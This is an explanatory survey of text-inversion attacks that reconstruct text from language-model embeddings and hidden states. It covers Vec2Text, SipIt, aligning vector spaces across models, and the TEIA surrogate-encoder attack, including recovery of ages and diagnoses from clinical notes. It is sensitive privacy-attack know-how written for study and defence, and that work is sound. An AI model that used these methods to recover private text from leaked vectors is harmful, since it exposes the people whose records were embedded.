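# Transfer of Trained Text Inverters Across Language Models, Layers and Languages

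## Text inverters and the access they need

A text inverter is a model that reconstructs a text from the vectors (lists of numbers) that another model computed for it. Language models compute such vectors for every input. Many modern search systems use models called encoders to compute a single vector for each document, then compare vectors instead of words. Companies keep these vectors in databases, often on someone else's servers, and tend to regard them as less sensitive than the text. How sensitive they are depends on how well inverters work. People who audit language models are also interested in inverters, because they want to find out what information is present at a given point in the computation.

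An inverter normally works only on vectors from the model, the layer and, for the most part, the language that supplied its training data. Two models' vectors for the same sentence share no coordinate system, so an inverter trained on one model cannot directly decode the other's vectors. Transfer means getting an inverter to work on a model, layer or language it was not trained on. How hard that is depends largely on access, meaning what an attacker or auditor can obtain from the target model, the one that produced the vectors.

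### From text to vectors

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors one layer at a time. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), a study of inversion from inside large language models, writes the path as

h_l(x) = ψ_l(E(T(x)))

where T splits the text x into tokens, E looks up their vectors and ψ_l applies the first l layers. The result, h_l(x), is the set of hidden states at layer l: one vector per token. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, information moves only from left to right. The hidden state at position five depends on the first five tokens and on nothing after them.

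An encoder condenses all this into one vector for the whole text, called the embedding. A common method is to average the last layer's hidden states over the tokens (mean pooling) and then scale the average to length one. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) uses this method for its own encoder. A six-word sentence and a sixty-word paragraph get embeddings of the same size.

A chatbot-type model does something else with its last layer. It converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In the notation of Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*,

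p(· | x) = softmax(W · norm(h_L(x)))

Here norm rescales the last hidden state, the matrix W turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities also contain much information about the prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered 27% of prompts exactly from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

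### How an inverter learns

The raw material is a set of pairs, each a text together with the vector the target model gave it. The inverter is itself a language model, which writes text one token at a time and takes the vector as an additional input. For a text of tokens x₁, …, xₙ with vector e, training adjusts the inverter's parameters θ to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, e; θ)

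The loss is low when the inverter gives each true token a high probability, given the vector and the true tokens before it. Supplying the true earlier tokens, rather than the inverter's own output, is called teacher forcing. In use, the inverter has only its own earlier output to rely on, so an early mistake can cause more mistakes later in the sentence.

A language model takes a sequence of vectors as input, so an inverter needs a small network to expand the single embedding into several vectors. This network accepts only embeddings of a fixed size, which matters for transfer. When Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied an existing inverter design to newer commercial encoders, they first had to change the code to accept vectors of 1,024 numbers as well as 1,536. They then had to train each inverter from scratch, because vectors of the same size from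 different models are not necessarily compatible.

### Vec2Text

Early inverters recovered rather little. Song and Raghunathan (2020) could retrieve over half the words of a text, without their order; Li and colleagues (2023) generated fluent sentences that resembled the original. The method that changed expectations was Vec2Text, by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It assumes that the attacker can send texts to the encoder and get their embeddings back, and it works in a loop:

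1. An inverter of the kind just described produces a first guess from the target embedding.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and obtains its embedding.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times. The strongest version keeps several candidate texts at each round and retains those whose embeddings lie closest to the target.

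On 32-token Wikipedia passages, with embeddings from the open encoder GTR-base, the first guess alone was almost never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 40.6%, and the search over several candidates raised it to 92%. Text length is the main obstacle to exact recovery. On OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the full method recovered 60.9% of the 32-token texts but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens.

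The loop depends on the queries in step 2. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that did not receive the embedding of its latest guess, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52% for the version with feedback. A bad first guess hardly matters, since the corrector did about as well as usual when it started from random tokens.

Vec2Text needs to query the encoder both to collect training pairs and during the attack. The training set for GTR-base had 5 million passages. Embedding that many passages of 70 tokens would have cost only about $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. But the whole process has to be repeated for each new encoder. Elaasar and Lopes repeated it with a corpus of 8.8 million passages, which took over 60 hours on five processors for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Their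 inverter recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly and 47.4% of health-related ones. These figures are not comparable with the 92%, because they allowed only five rounds of correction and no search over candidates. Vec2Text performs poorly when trained on few pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 pairs from each of four encoders, its Rouge-L, a word-overlap score explained below, stayed under 20 out of 100.

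### Four forms of access

An attacker's position falls roughly into one of four cases. From strongest to weakest:

1. **Weights.** The attacker has a copy of the target model, can run it on any text, read off any layer and compute gradients.
2. **Queries.** The attacker can send texts of its own choice to the target model and receive the vectors, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can.
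3. **Leaked pairs.** The attacker holds a fixed collection of texts with their vectors, but cannot test a new guess.
4. **Vectors alone.** The attacker holds, say, a stolen database of embeddings, with no texts and perhaps no idea which encoder made them.

Each case includes those below it. An attacker with the weights can answer its own queries, queries generate pairs, and pairs contain vectors. The cases still differ greatly, and quantity matters within each. Chen and colleagues report that earlier attacks used between 8,000 and 5 million pairs. The kind of vector also matters, because an attacker who intercepts the hidden state of every token is far better off than one with a single embedding for the whole text.

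Even a thief in the lowest position, with vectors alone, can sometimes gain query access to the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that the documents a search system returns are enough to identify its encoder among 13 candidates, without seeing any vectors. The method assumes that the document collection is public and that the right encoder is among the candidates. If both assumptions hold and the encoder is on sale or free to download, the thief can obtain it and run queries.

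The term "zero-shot" does not reliably indicate what access an inverter needs. Strictly, it means using an inverter on a new target without training on that target's vectors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) uses it for a method that trains nothing on the target and needs only one vector, but also needs a live service because it constantly queries the target encoder to score each candidate text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who cannot query the encoder and knows nothing about it. That attacker still needs a large stolen database, because the method first trains a translator on the target's vectors, typically a million of them. Third-party summaries can also mislead. The comparison table of Raelijohn and colleagues lists ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but the method's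 central equation also requires the matching texts.

### Exact recovery with the weights: SipIt

An attacker who has a model's weights and hidden states may not need a trained inverter. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different last-token hidden states.

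The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a power series describes it around every point), and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One hand-built choice of weights gives the two prompts different hidden states, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same hidden state with probability zero. Gradient descent does not change this, because its steps cannot map a region with volume to a set with no volume.

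The theorem assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic. Deployed models don't quite meet either assumption, so experimental evidence matters too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model they tested and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest hidden states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits.

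Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt one token at a time from left to right, using the fact that each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and the hidden prompt is "a b". The attacker runs the model on a, b and c separately and finds that only a reproduces the observed state at position one. The attacker then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that "a b" reproduces the state at position two. For a prompt of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size. In practice, SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try early. On 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, it took 28 seconds on average, against more than an hour when candidates were tried in random order. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including those made of random tokens.

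Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, obtained the same 100% when they ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own variant is slower and reached 97.5% at best, but it shows that in this kind of attack, the attacker can tell a failed recovery from a successful one without having the original text. A wrong token fails to reproduce the observed hidden state, and the mismatch grows at every later position. Vec2Text's queries allow a similar check, since a guess whose embedding matches the target exactly is almost certainly the original.

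SipIt fits only at the top of the list because it has two requirements. It needs the same model, since it tests tokens by recomputing the observed vector, and under another model's weights even the correct token would not match. It also needs the hidden state at every position, a condition that Bell's summary of the algorithm omits. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Trained inverters also benefit from full sequences of hidden states. One that Bell trained on them recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly, but none after the defender added suitably shaped noise.

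### Measuring a reconstruction

Most inverters return something between the exact text and nonsense, and the same output can score very differently on the usual measures. In an example from the Vec2Text paper, the original sentence begins "Nabo Gass (25 August, 1954 in Ebingen, Germany)" and continues "is a German painter and glass artist". The inverter's first guess was "Nabo Gass (11 August 1974 in Erlangen, Germany) is an artist", and three more guesses followed. The cosines below are those of Morris and colleagues; the Rouge-L and BLEU scores come from counting words and ignoring punctuation.

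| Guess | Errors | Cosine | Rouge-L | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day, year, town; most of the occupation missing | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0 | no |
| 2 | Day and town, plus a stray "b." | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.57 | no |
| 3 | One missing comma | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |
| 4 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |

Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. For the first guess, that sequence is "Nabo, Gass, August, in, Germany, is, artist", which covers seven of the guess's 11 words and seven of the original's 15. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions. BLEU counts shared unbroken runs of one, two, three and four words and combines the four results by multiplying, so the first guess gets zero because it shares no run of three words with the original. BLEU-1 counts single words only. Exact match is the share of texts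 recovered completely, so a text with even one wrong comma doesn't count.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, from −1 to 1. In this example the vectors are the embeddings of the guess and of the original, and the second guess scores 0.99 despite having the wrong birthday and the wrong town. For a privacy attack, those details may be the only ones that matter. Cosines from different papers may not refer to the same comparison. Chen and colleagues compute theirs between converted vectors and the vectors they should resemble, before the inverter generates any text.

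Two other measures don't use word overlap. Top-1 accuracy applies to methods that convert one model's vectors into another's. Jha and colleagues count how often the converted vector is closer to the correct target vector than to any other in a batch of 8,192. For emails, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaks any information about the original. It answered yes more than 80% of the time for every encoder, but this test is easy to pass because getting the topic right is enough.

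These scores mean little without a baseline, because an inverter writes fluent sentences whatever vector it receives, and two unrelated English sentences usually share some words. A random-vector baseline measures this effect by feeding the inverter meaningless vectors and scoring the output as usual. With this baseline, Chen and colleagues got a Rouge-L of 7.09 out of 100, a BLEU-1 of 11.63 and a cosine of −0.04. Their method reaches a Rouge-L of about 10 from a single leaked pair, which they call partial success. That is about three points above the random-vector score.

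The baseline cosine depends on the embedding space. Morris and colleagues had GPT-4 guess prompts from a few examples and the most likely next tokens. The guesses had cosines of 0.75 to 0.79 with the originals, but their BLEU scores were only 3 to 6 out of 100 and none matched exactly. A cosine of 0.75 is poor in that space, though it would be impressive in the space where random vectors score −0.04. Chance top-1 accuracy is one in 8,192, but that can be the wrong baseline, because Jha and colleagues got perfect top-1 accuracy for some pairs of related encoders with no conversion. A baseline matters most with a yes/no judge, because an inverter that has learned to write office emails will mention meetings and attachments on any input, and some of these mentions will be right.

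Exact match is the safest of the measures, but it is weaker evidence when texts are short and formulaic. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, but these were only 60 to 80 characters long, and they note that repetitive forms such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped. They did not test how often the inverter succeeds with shuffled or missing embeddings. That rate is unlikely to be high, since the inverter would still have to guess the disease or drug.

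## Why vectors from different models do not match, and what they share

An inverter given vectors from a model it was not trained on will usually produce fluent text on the wrong subject, because the directions it learned to interpret have different meanings in the other model's space.

### Why the coordinates differ

Vectors from different models do not match because of how encoders learn. Training moves related texts together and unrelated texts apart. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) that the loss usually depends only on distances or dot products between vectors. Rotating or mirroring the whole space changes none of these, so every rotated or mirrored copy of a good space is equally good, and which one a training run reaches depends on chance. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella,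 Maiorca and colleagues trained the same small network several times on the same images of handwritten digits. The resulting spaces had nearly the same shape but different orientations.

Dimension, mean and scale differ too. The number of coordinates is a design choice, and the encoders that Jha and colleagues used produce 512, 768 or 2,560 numbers per text. The average vector also varies from space to space, and it can be large. In the space of E5, one of these encoders, a baseline that matched texts hardly better than chance still produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.83 to the correct ones. This is possible only if E5's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text. Differences in mean and scale are easy to remove, unlike the rotation. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) subtracts each space's average vector and rescales every vector to length one, which requires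 only a collection of vectors.

Jha and colleagues also compared different encoders' vectors for the same texts without converting them. When the encoders had different backbones (the pretrained networks that developers adapt into encoders), the average cosine was between −0.03 and 0.04, which is typical of two random directions in 768 dimensions. Encoders that share the BERT backbone were much closer, with cosines of 0.68 for GTE and E5, 0.56 for GTE and Stella, and 0.38 for Stella and E5. Adapting the same pretrained network probably leaves part of its coordinate system in place. A common average direction may account for some of the 0.68 but not all of it, since GTE and E5 are among the related encoders with perfect top-1 accuracy before any conversion.

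### What the spaces share

Two spaces can differ in every coordinate and still agree on how texts relate to each other. Suppose that two models embed three short texts in two dimensions, and that Model 2's vectors are Model 1's turned by about 53 degrees:

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cosines to the first and third texts, in either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| My flight is delayed | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
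| My train is late | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Add two eggs | (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |

The rotation changes every coordinate but preserves the cosines between vectors. In the terminology of *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the two models are similar, because texts have the same neighbours in both, but not aligned, because the same information lies along different directions. An inverter takes coordinates as input, so similarity alone does not help it.

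The last column is what Moschella and colleagues call a relative representation. It describes a text x by its cosines to fixed anchor texts a₁, …, aₖ:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

where e(x) is the embedding of x. The anchors here are the first and third texts. Rotation, reflection and rescaling leave relative representations unchanged, but a shift does not. Adding (1, 1) to all of Model 1's vectors would raise the cosine between the first and third texts from 0 to 0.89, so the two spaces need centring first.

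Moschella and colleagues tested relative representations on FastText and Word2Vec, two older models that give each English word a single vector. Over about 20,000 words, the two models' vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Replacing each vector with its relative representation, a list of the word's similarities to 300 anchor words, raised the average to 0.86. Because these similarities are mostly positive, even unrelated words can have lists with a high cosine similarity, so ranking the matches gives better evidence. A word's closest match in the other model was usually the word itself, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Its other neighbours matched less closely. The overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in one model and in the other was only 0.34 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

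To use relative representations, an attacker needs the anchors' vectors from both models, which requires leaked pairs or query access. The inverter must also have been trained on relative representations. To reuse an existing inverter, the attacker has to undo the rotation instead.

### Finding the rotation

Suppose the attacker has both models' vectors for the same texts, arranged as the columns of two matrices X and Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that brings X as close as possible to Y:

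minimize ‖QX − Y‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

Q does not change the lengths of the vectors, so only one term of the expanded square depends on it: the sum of the dot products between the rotated vectors and their targets. The solution is the Q that makes this sum largest. It comes from the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations or reflections, U and V, and a set of stretching factors, Σ:

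YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, Q* = UVᵀ

The solution, Q*, keeps the rotations and drops the stretching. For the three texts above, Q* has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and converts Model 1's vectors exactly into Model 2's.

Real encoders' dot products agree only approximately. Maystre and colleagues proved that if the two models' dot products differ by δ (as a root mean square over pairs of texts), the mean squared distance between the converted vectors and their targets is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the dimension. This guarantee is weak. In 768 dimensions the bound is about 39δ, while perpendicular vectors of length one have a squared distance of only 2, so the bound is informative only if the dot products agree to within about 0.05. In their tests, the distances were well below the bound.

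Their experiment tested every pairing of seven text encoders, with one embedding the documents and the other embedding the search queries. Search failed almost completely with the raw vectors. It worked after they converted the query vectors with a rotation fitted to 10,000 documents, and fitting the rotation to more documents improved search only slightly. They padded the shorter vectors with zeros when two encoders had different dimensions.

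Search works as long as the right documents are nearest to the query. An inverter takes the converted vector itself as input, so errors in that vector probably affect it more. Conversion can also become more accurate with little benefit to search. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), which studied models that embed both images and text, subtracting the mean before rotating mainly improved the cosine between matching vectors and made almost no difference to retrieval of the right class.

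### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that separately trained models agree because they are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They argued that text and images both reflect the same world, that few representations suit many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find one that does. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model, which saw the images, and in a language model, which saw the captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

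Jha and colleagues conjecture, in a stronger form, that networks with the same objective and the same kind of data converge so closely that a translation between their spaces can be learned without any matching pairs. This version covers fewer models but matters more for privacy, because it would let a thief who has only the vectors use an inverter built for another encoder. Their main evidence is that their translator, vec2vec, works. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a comparable result for brain recordings of people looking at pictures. One rotation per person was enough to pick out the matching picture in another person's data 82% of the time.

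*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves an idealized case. JEPAs are networks that learn to give similar embeddings to two inputs paired as views of the same thing. If separately trained JEPAs learn from pairs that link the same states of the world, they solve the same problem in different coordinates, so their solutions differ only by a rotation. If the pairs differ, a second theorem limits the remaining mismatch. The proof assumes a finite world, unlimited data and inputs that fully determine the underlying state, and text meets none of these conditions exactly. But the theorem also covers a form of contrastive learning, the approach behind most text encoders, so it is a plausible explanation of why text encoders agree.

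The same work shows why the strong form is demanding. If two sets of embeddings match exactly after a rotation, k pairs in general position determine that rotation in k dimensions. Without pairs, means and covariances cannot identify the rotation, at least when the embeddings have zero mean and equal spread in all directions, because rotating them leaves these statistics unchanged. A method without pairs has to rely on finer structure, such as how clusters of texts lie relative to each other.

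Doshi and colleagues instead start from the structure of language, using artificial languages that share the upper levels of a grammar but differ in vocabulary and low-level rules. Models that were each trained on just one of these languages developed similar neighbourhoods in their middle layers. The shared grammar explains this similarity, but it gives no reason to expect the models to use the same coordinates.

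### The critics, and what transfer needs

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with many more candidates. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not fine distinctions.

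This criticism applies much less to transfer between text models. In the large collections, pairs of models that handle the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours, although one of those pairs was two sizes of the same language model. Better evidence comes from six language models of different families. When Koepke and colleagues ranked the distances between captions within a single category, the models' rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

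Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when the vectors are unrelated, and that searching many layers for the best match inflates them further. They corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, which compares all pairwise similarities at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that agreement on which items are connected extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely.

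The finding about distances is more serious for transfer, because a rotation preserves distances exactly and so cannot correct differences in them. But both studies compared language models with vision models, and text encoders seem to match each other better. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports linear CKA scores of 0.595 to 0.881 between text encoders, including commercial ones. These scores may be inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe, but a practical test supports them. Gorbett and Jana trained classifiers on one encoder's vectors and tested them on another encoder's vectors, converted by a linear map plus a shift. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons, and from 97.0% to 91.2% in the other. However, this tests only whether the converted vectors preserve a text's broad category, and an inverter needs the text's details.

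Hidden states are less promising. Gorbett and Jana found that linear maps between language models worked only in the last one or two layers. Balestriero and LeCun's theory also predicts only partial agreement between models trained to predict the next token. Such a model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share wording and style as well as subject matter.

Other critics question what the agreement means. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a geometry but not that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. It may instead reflect the conditions under which people produced all the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement comes from spurious correlations. An attacker can ignore the first dispute, since two encoders are just as easy to translate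 between if they agree only because they learned from the same web pages.

Transfer therefore requires the distances between the texts being inverted to be approximately the same in both models, and a way to find the map from one model's vectors to the other's. It does not require the models to converge on one true representation. Similar distances between other texts are not enough. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages to convert GTR vectors into E5 vectors. It found the right match for 84% of texts similar to its training data but only 1% of hospital records, although the average cosine similarity between the converted and actual E5 vectors barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Hospital records resemble one another, so telling them apart probably depends on small differences in distance, and an inverter would need the same differences to recover a diagnosis.

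## Training a surrogate encoder on leaked pairs

Leaked pairs show where the same texts lie in two models' spaces, so an attacker can use them to estimate the map between the spaces. Suppose a breach of an online database exposes a few thousand documents with their embeddings, and many more embeddings without documents. The attacker cannot query the encoder and may not know which one it is. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for this case, which later papers call TEIA. The attacker uses the leaked pairs to train a surrogate that imitates the target encoder, embeds any amount of other text with it, and trains an inverter on the resulting pairs. If the surrogate is accurate enough, the inverter should also work on the real embeddings.

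The simpler option is to train an inverter on the leaked pairs alone, which Huang and colleagues call the direct attack. They ask how much the surrogate adds to this attack.

The method grew out of a master's thesis from the same laboratory, Wei-En Chen's *Open-World Document Embedding Inversion Attack Under Limited Query Access* (2023). Chen also trained a surrogate, but allowed the attacker 200 queries and tried to recover only a document's most important words. At best, 75% of the top five words were correct. Huang and colleagues used no queries and tried to recover whole sentences.

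### How the surrogate learns

The surrogate consists of a public encoder g, usually GTR-base, and a linear adapter A:

φ̂(x) = A · g(x)

Training changes the adapter but not the encoder. The adapter can also convert GTR's 768-dimensional embeddings to the 1,536 dimensions of an OpenAI embedding.

Two losses make the surrogate imitate the target. For a batch of N leaked texts, let E_P be the matrix of real embeddings and E_S the matrix of surrogate embeddings, with one text per row and d numbers in each row. The first loss compares the two vectors for each text:

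L_intra = (1/Nd) ‖E_P − E_S‖²

The other compares relations between texts. Q_P holds the cosine between every two real embeddings in the batch, and Q_S holds the same for the surrogate:

L_inter = (1/N²) ‖Q_P − Q_S‖²

Suppose the real embeddings of two texts are 37 degrees apart in a plane, so their cosine is 0.8. If the surrogate turns both by 10 degrees in the same direction, L_intra is 0.015 and L_inter is zero. If it turns each 10 degrees away from the other, L_intra is still 0.015, but the cosine drops to 0.55 and L_inter rises to 0.032. Both losses are zero when the surrogate reproduces every vector exactly, so L_inter matters only when the surrogate is imperfect. In that case, it discourages errors that change the similarities between texts.

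The number of pairs also limits what the surrogate can learn from these losses. With 500 pairs, a linear adapter with 768 inputs can generally match every leaked embedding exactly, so a perfect fit would be little evidence of how well the surrogate handles new texts. With 8,000 pairs, the adapter no longer has enough freedom to match them all exactly.

The attacker then embeds an external corpus with the surrogate. No real embeddings exist for these texts, so Huang and colleagues add a discriminator C, a classifier that estimates the probability that a vector is real. The discriminator and the surrogate train in turns, one to tell the two kinds of vector apart and the other to prevent it:

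L_adv = min over φ̂, max over C of: E[log C(e_p)] + E[log(1 − C(e_t))]

Here e_p is a real embedding, e_t is a surrogate embedding of an external text, and E denotes an average. This loss makes the real and surrogate embeddings look alike as groups, but it cannot ensure that each text gets the right vector. A surrogate that swapped the vectors of recipes and lawsuits could still fool the discriminator. Only the leaked pairs prevent this. Training the discriminator doesn't require texts, so an attacker could also use stolen embeddings whose texts are unknown, but Huang and colleagues use only those from the leaked pairs.

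The inverter is DialoGPT-small, a small conversational language model. It learns from the leaked texts with their real embeddings and from the external texts with their surrogate embeddings. Its loss, L_LM, is the usual one for inverters. Everything trains together on the sum

L_final = L_LM + L_intra + L_inter + L_adv

Huang and colleagues also enlarge the leaked set by having a language model rewrite its sentences with synonyms.

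### Results with 8,000 pairs

The tests covered three target encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and the open models Sentence-BERT and Sentence-T5. The texts came from QNLI (questions and answers based on Wikipedia), IMDB (film reviews) and AG News. For each dataset, the attacker had 8,000 leaked pairs and an external corpus from the same source. The table gives Rouge-L on a scale from 0 to 1, first for the direct attack and then for TEIA.

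| Texts | OpenAI | Sentence-BERT | Sentence-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
| IMDB | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.16 |
| AG News | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.10 |

The surrogate helps in every case and roughly doubles the score on AG News, but the scores are low. In the best case, the reconstruction and the original share about a fifth of their words in order. Huang and colleagues report no random-vector baseline. Chen and colleagues measured one of 0.07 for ALGEN, but on other texts and with another inverter. It is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the direct attack recovers almost no wording from AG News.

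TEIA does better at recovering the subject. Huang and colleagues compared Sentence-BERT embeddings of each original and its reconstruction. For QNLI with OpenAI embeddings, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.48. ChatGPT's ratings of the same reconstructions rose from 0.30 to 0.44 out of 1. The ratings covered fluency and coherence as well as meaning, and TEIA's output was much more fluent, so part of the gain in ratings may reflect style.

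The external corpus does not have to match the stolen texts closely. Replacing it with PersonaChat, a collection of casual conversations, lowered the cosine similarity for Sentence-BERT from 0.49 to 0.44 on QNLI, from 0.45 to 0.43 on IMDB and from 0.41 to 0.36 on AG News. Huang and colleagues call this the out-of-domain setting, but the leaked pairs still came from the same dataset as the stolen texts. In a master's thesis of the same title, Huang (2024) reports that enlarging the corpus stops helping at about 50,000 texts.

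Huang and colleagues tested the imitation by comparing TEIA with an attacker who embeds the external corpus with the true encoder. On QNLI with 8,000 pairs, TEIA's cosine score was 0.48, about 77% of that attacker's score. Across the three datasets, TEIA reached roughly 50% of the attacker's score with 2,000 pairs and over 70% with 8,000. These percentages are ratios of cosine scores, not shares of text recovered. The QNLI result implies that the attacker with the true encoder scored about 0.62, so even a perfect surrogate would leave this inverter well short of verbatim recovery.

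The thesis also tests a defence that adds random noise to Sentence-BERT embeddings of IMDB reviews. The noise weakened both attacks, though TEIA still outperformed the direct attack. The noise also made the embeddings much less useful. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to below 60% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.15.

### Where the improvement comes from

Huang and colleagues repeated the QNLI test with parts of the method removed. Each cell gives Rouge-L, then cosine.

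| Training | 500 pairs | 8,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked pairs only (direct attack) | 0.062, 0.061 | 0.126, 0.326 |
| External texts added, surrogate untrained | 0.100, 0.131 | 0.170, 0.407 |
| Surrogate trained with discriminator only | 0.119, 0.166 | 0.191, 0.474 |
| Surrogate trained with L_intra and L_inter only | 0.125, 0.180 | 0.198, 0.490 |
| Full method | 0.137, 0.203 | 0.193, 0.489 |

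The surrogate in the second row is untrained, so it has learned nothing about the target's coordinates, yet adding it accounts for between half and two-thirds of the total improvement. Much of TEIA's advantage over the direct attack therefore seems to come from giving the inverter more text to learn from, and the rest from imitating the encoder. The discriminator helps when pairs are scarce, but with 8,000 pairs the full method scores very slightly lower than the two matching losses alone.

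Data augmentation may also explain some of the improvement. In another comparison in the thesis, TEIA had a Rouge-L of 0.149 and a cosine of 0.342 without augmentation. Synonym rewrites raised these to 0.178 and 0.450. Swapping words raised them further, to 0.193 and 0.549, but Huang judged the sentences from the synonym version to be better. The thesis does not name the dataset or target encoder for this comparison, or state whether the direct attack in the main results also trained on augmented texts. If the direct attack did not, some of the improvement attributed to the surrogate in the main results comes from augmentation.

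The choice of public encoder matters little. Huang tried all three target encoders as surrogates for one another:

| Target | OpenAI surrogate | Sentence-BERT surrogate | Sentence-T5 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.492 | 0.487 | 0.474 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.483 |
| Sentence-T5 | 0.437 | 0.430 | 0.429 |

Huang concludes that the attacker does not need to know which encoder produced the embeddings. The table supports this, but it also points to a weakness in the method. When the surrogate uses the target's own encoder, an adapter that leaves every vector unchanged would imitate the target perfectly, so the attack should score about 0.62, the same as an attacker with the true encoder. It scored only 0.49 to 0.50 for OpenAI and Sentence-BERT. Training apparently fails to produce the right adapter even when a perfect one exists, which would also help explain why a better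 choice of encoder makes so little difference.

### The clinical notes

Huang and colleagues tested their attack on MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive-care records. They reduced each note to its first sentence and gave the attacker 4,000 leaked pairs, with Sentence-BERT as the target and PersonaChat as the external corpus. They then used a program that recognises medical terms to measure how many of the details in the original notes reappeared in the reconstructions.

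| Detail | TEIA | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.8% | 7.8% |
| Sex | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Disease | 79.1% | 19.4% |
| Symptom | 79.5% | 22.2% |
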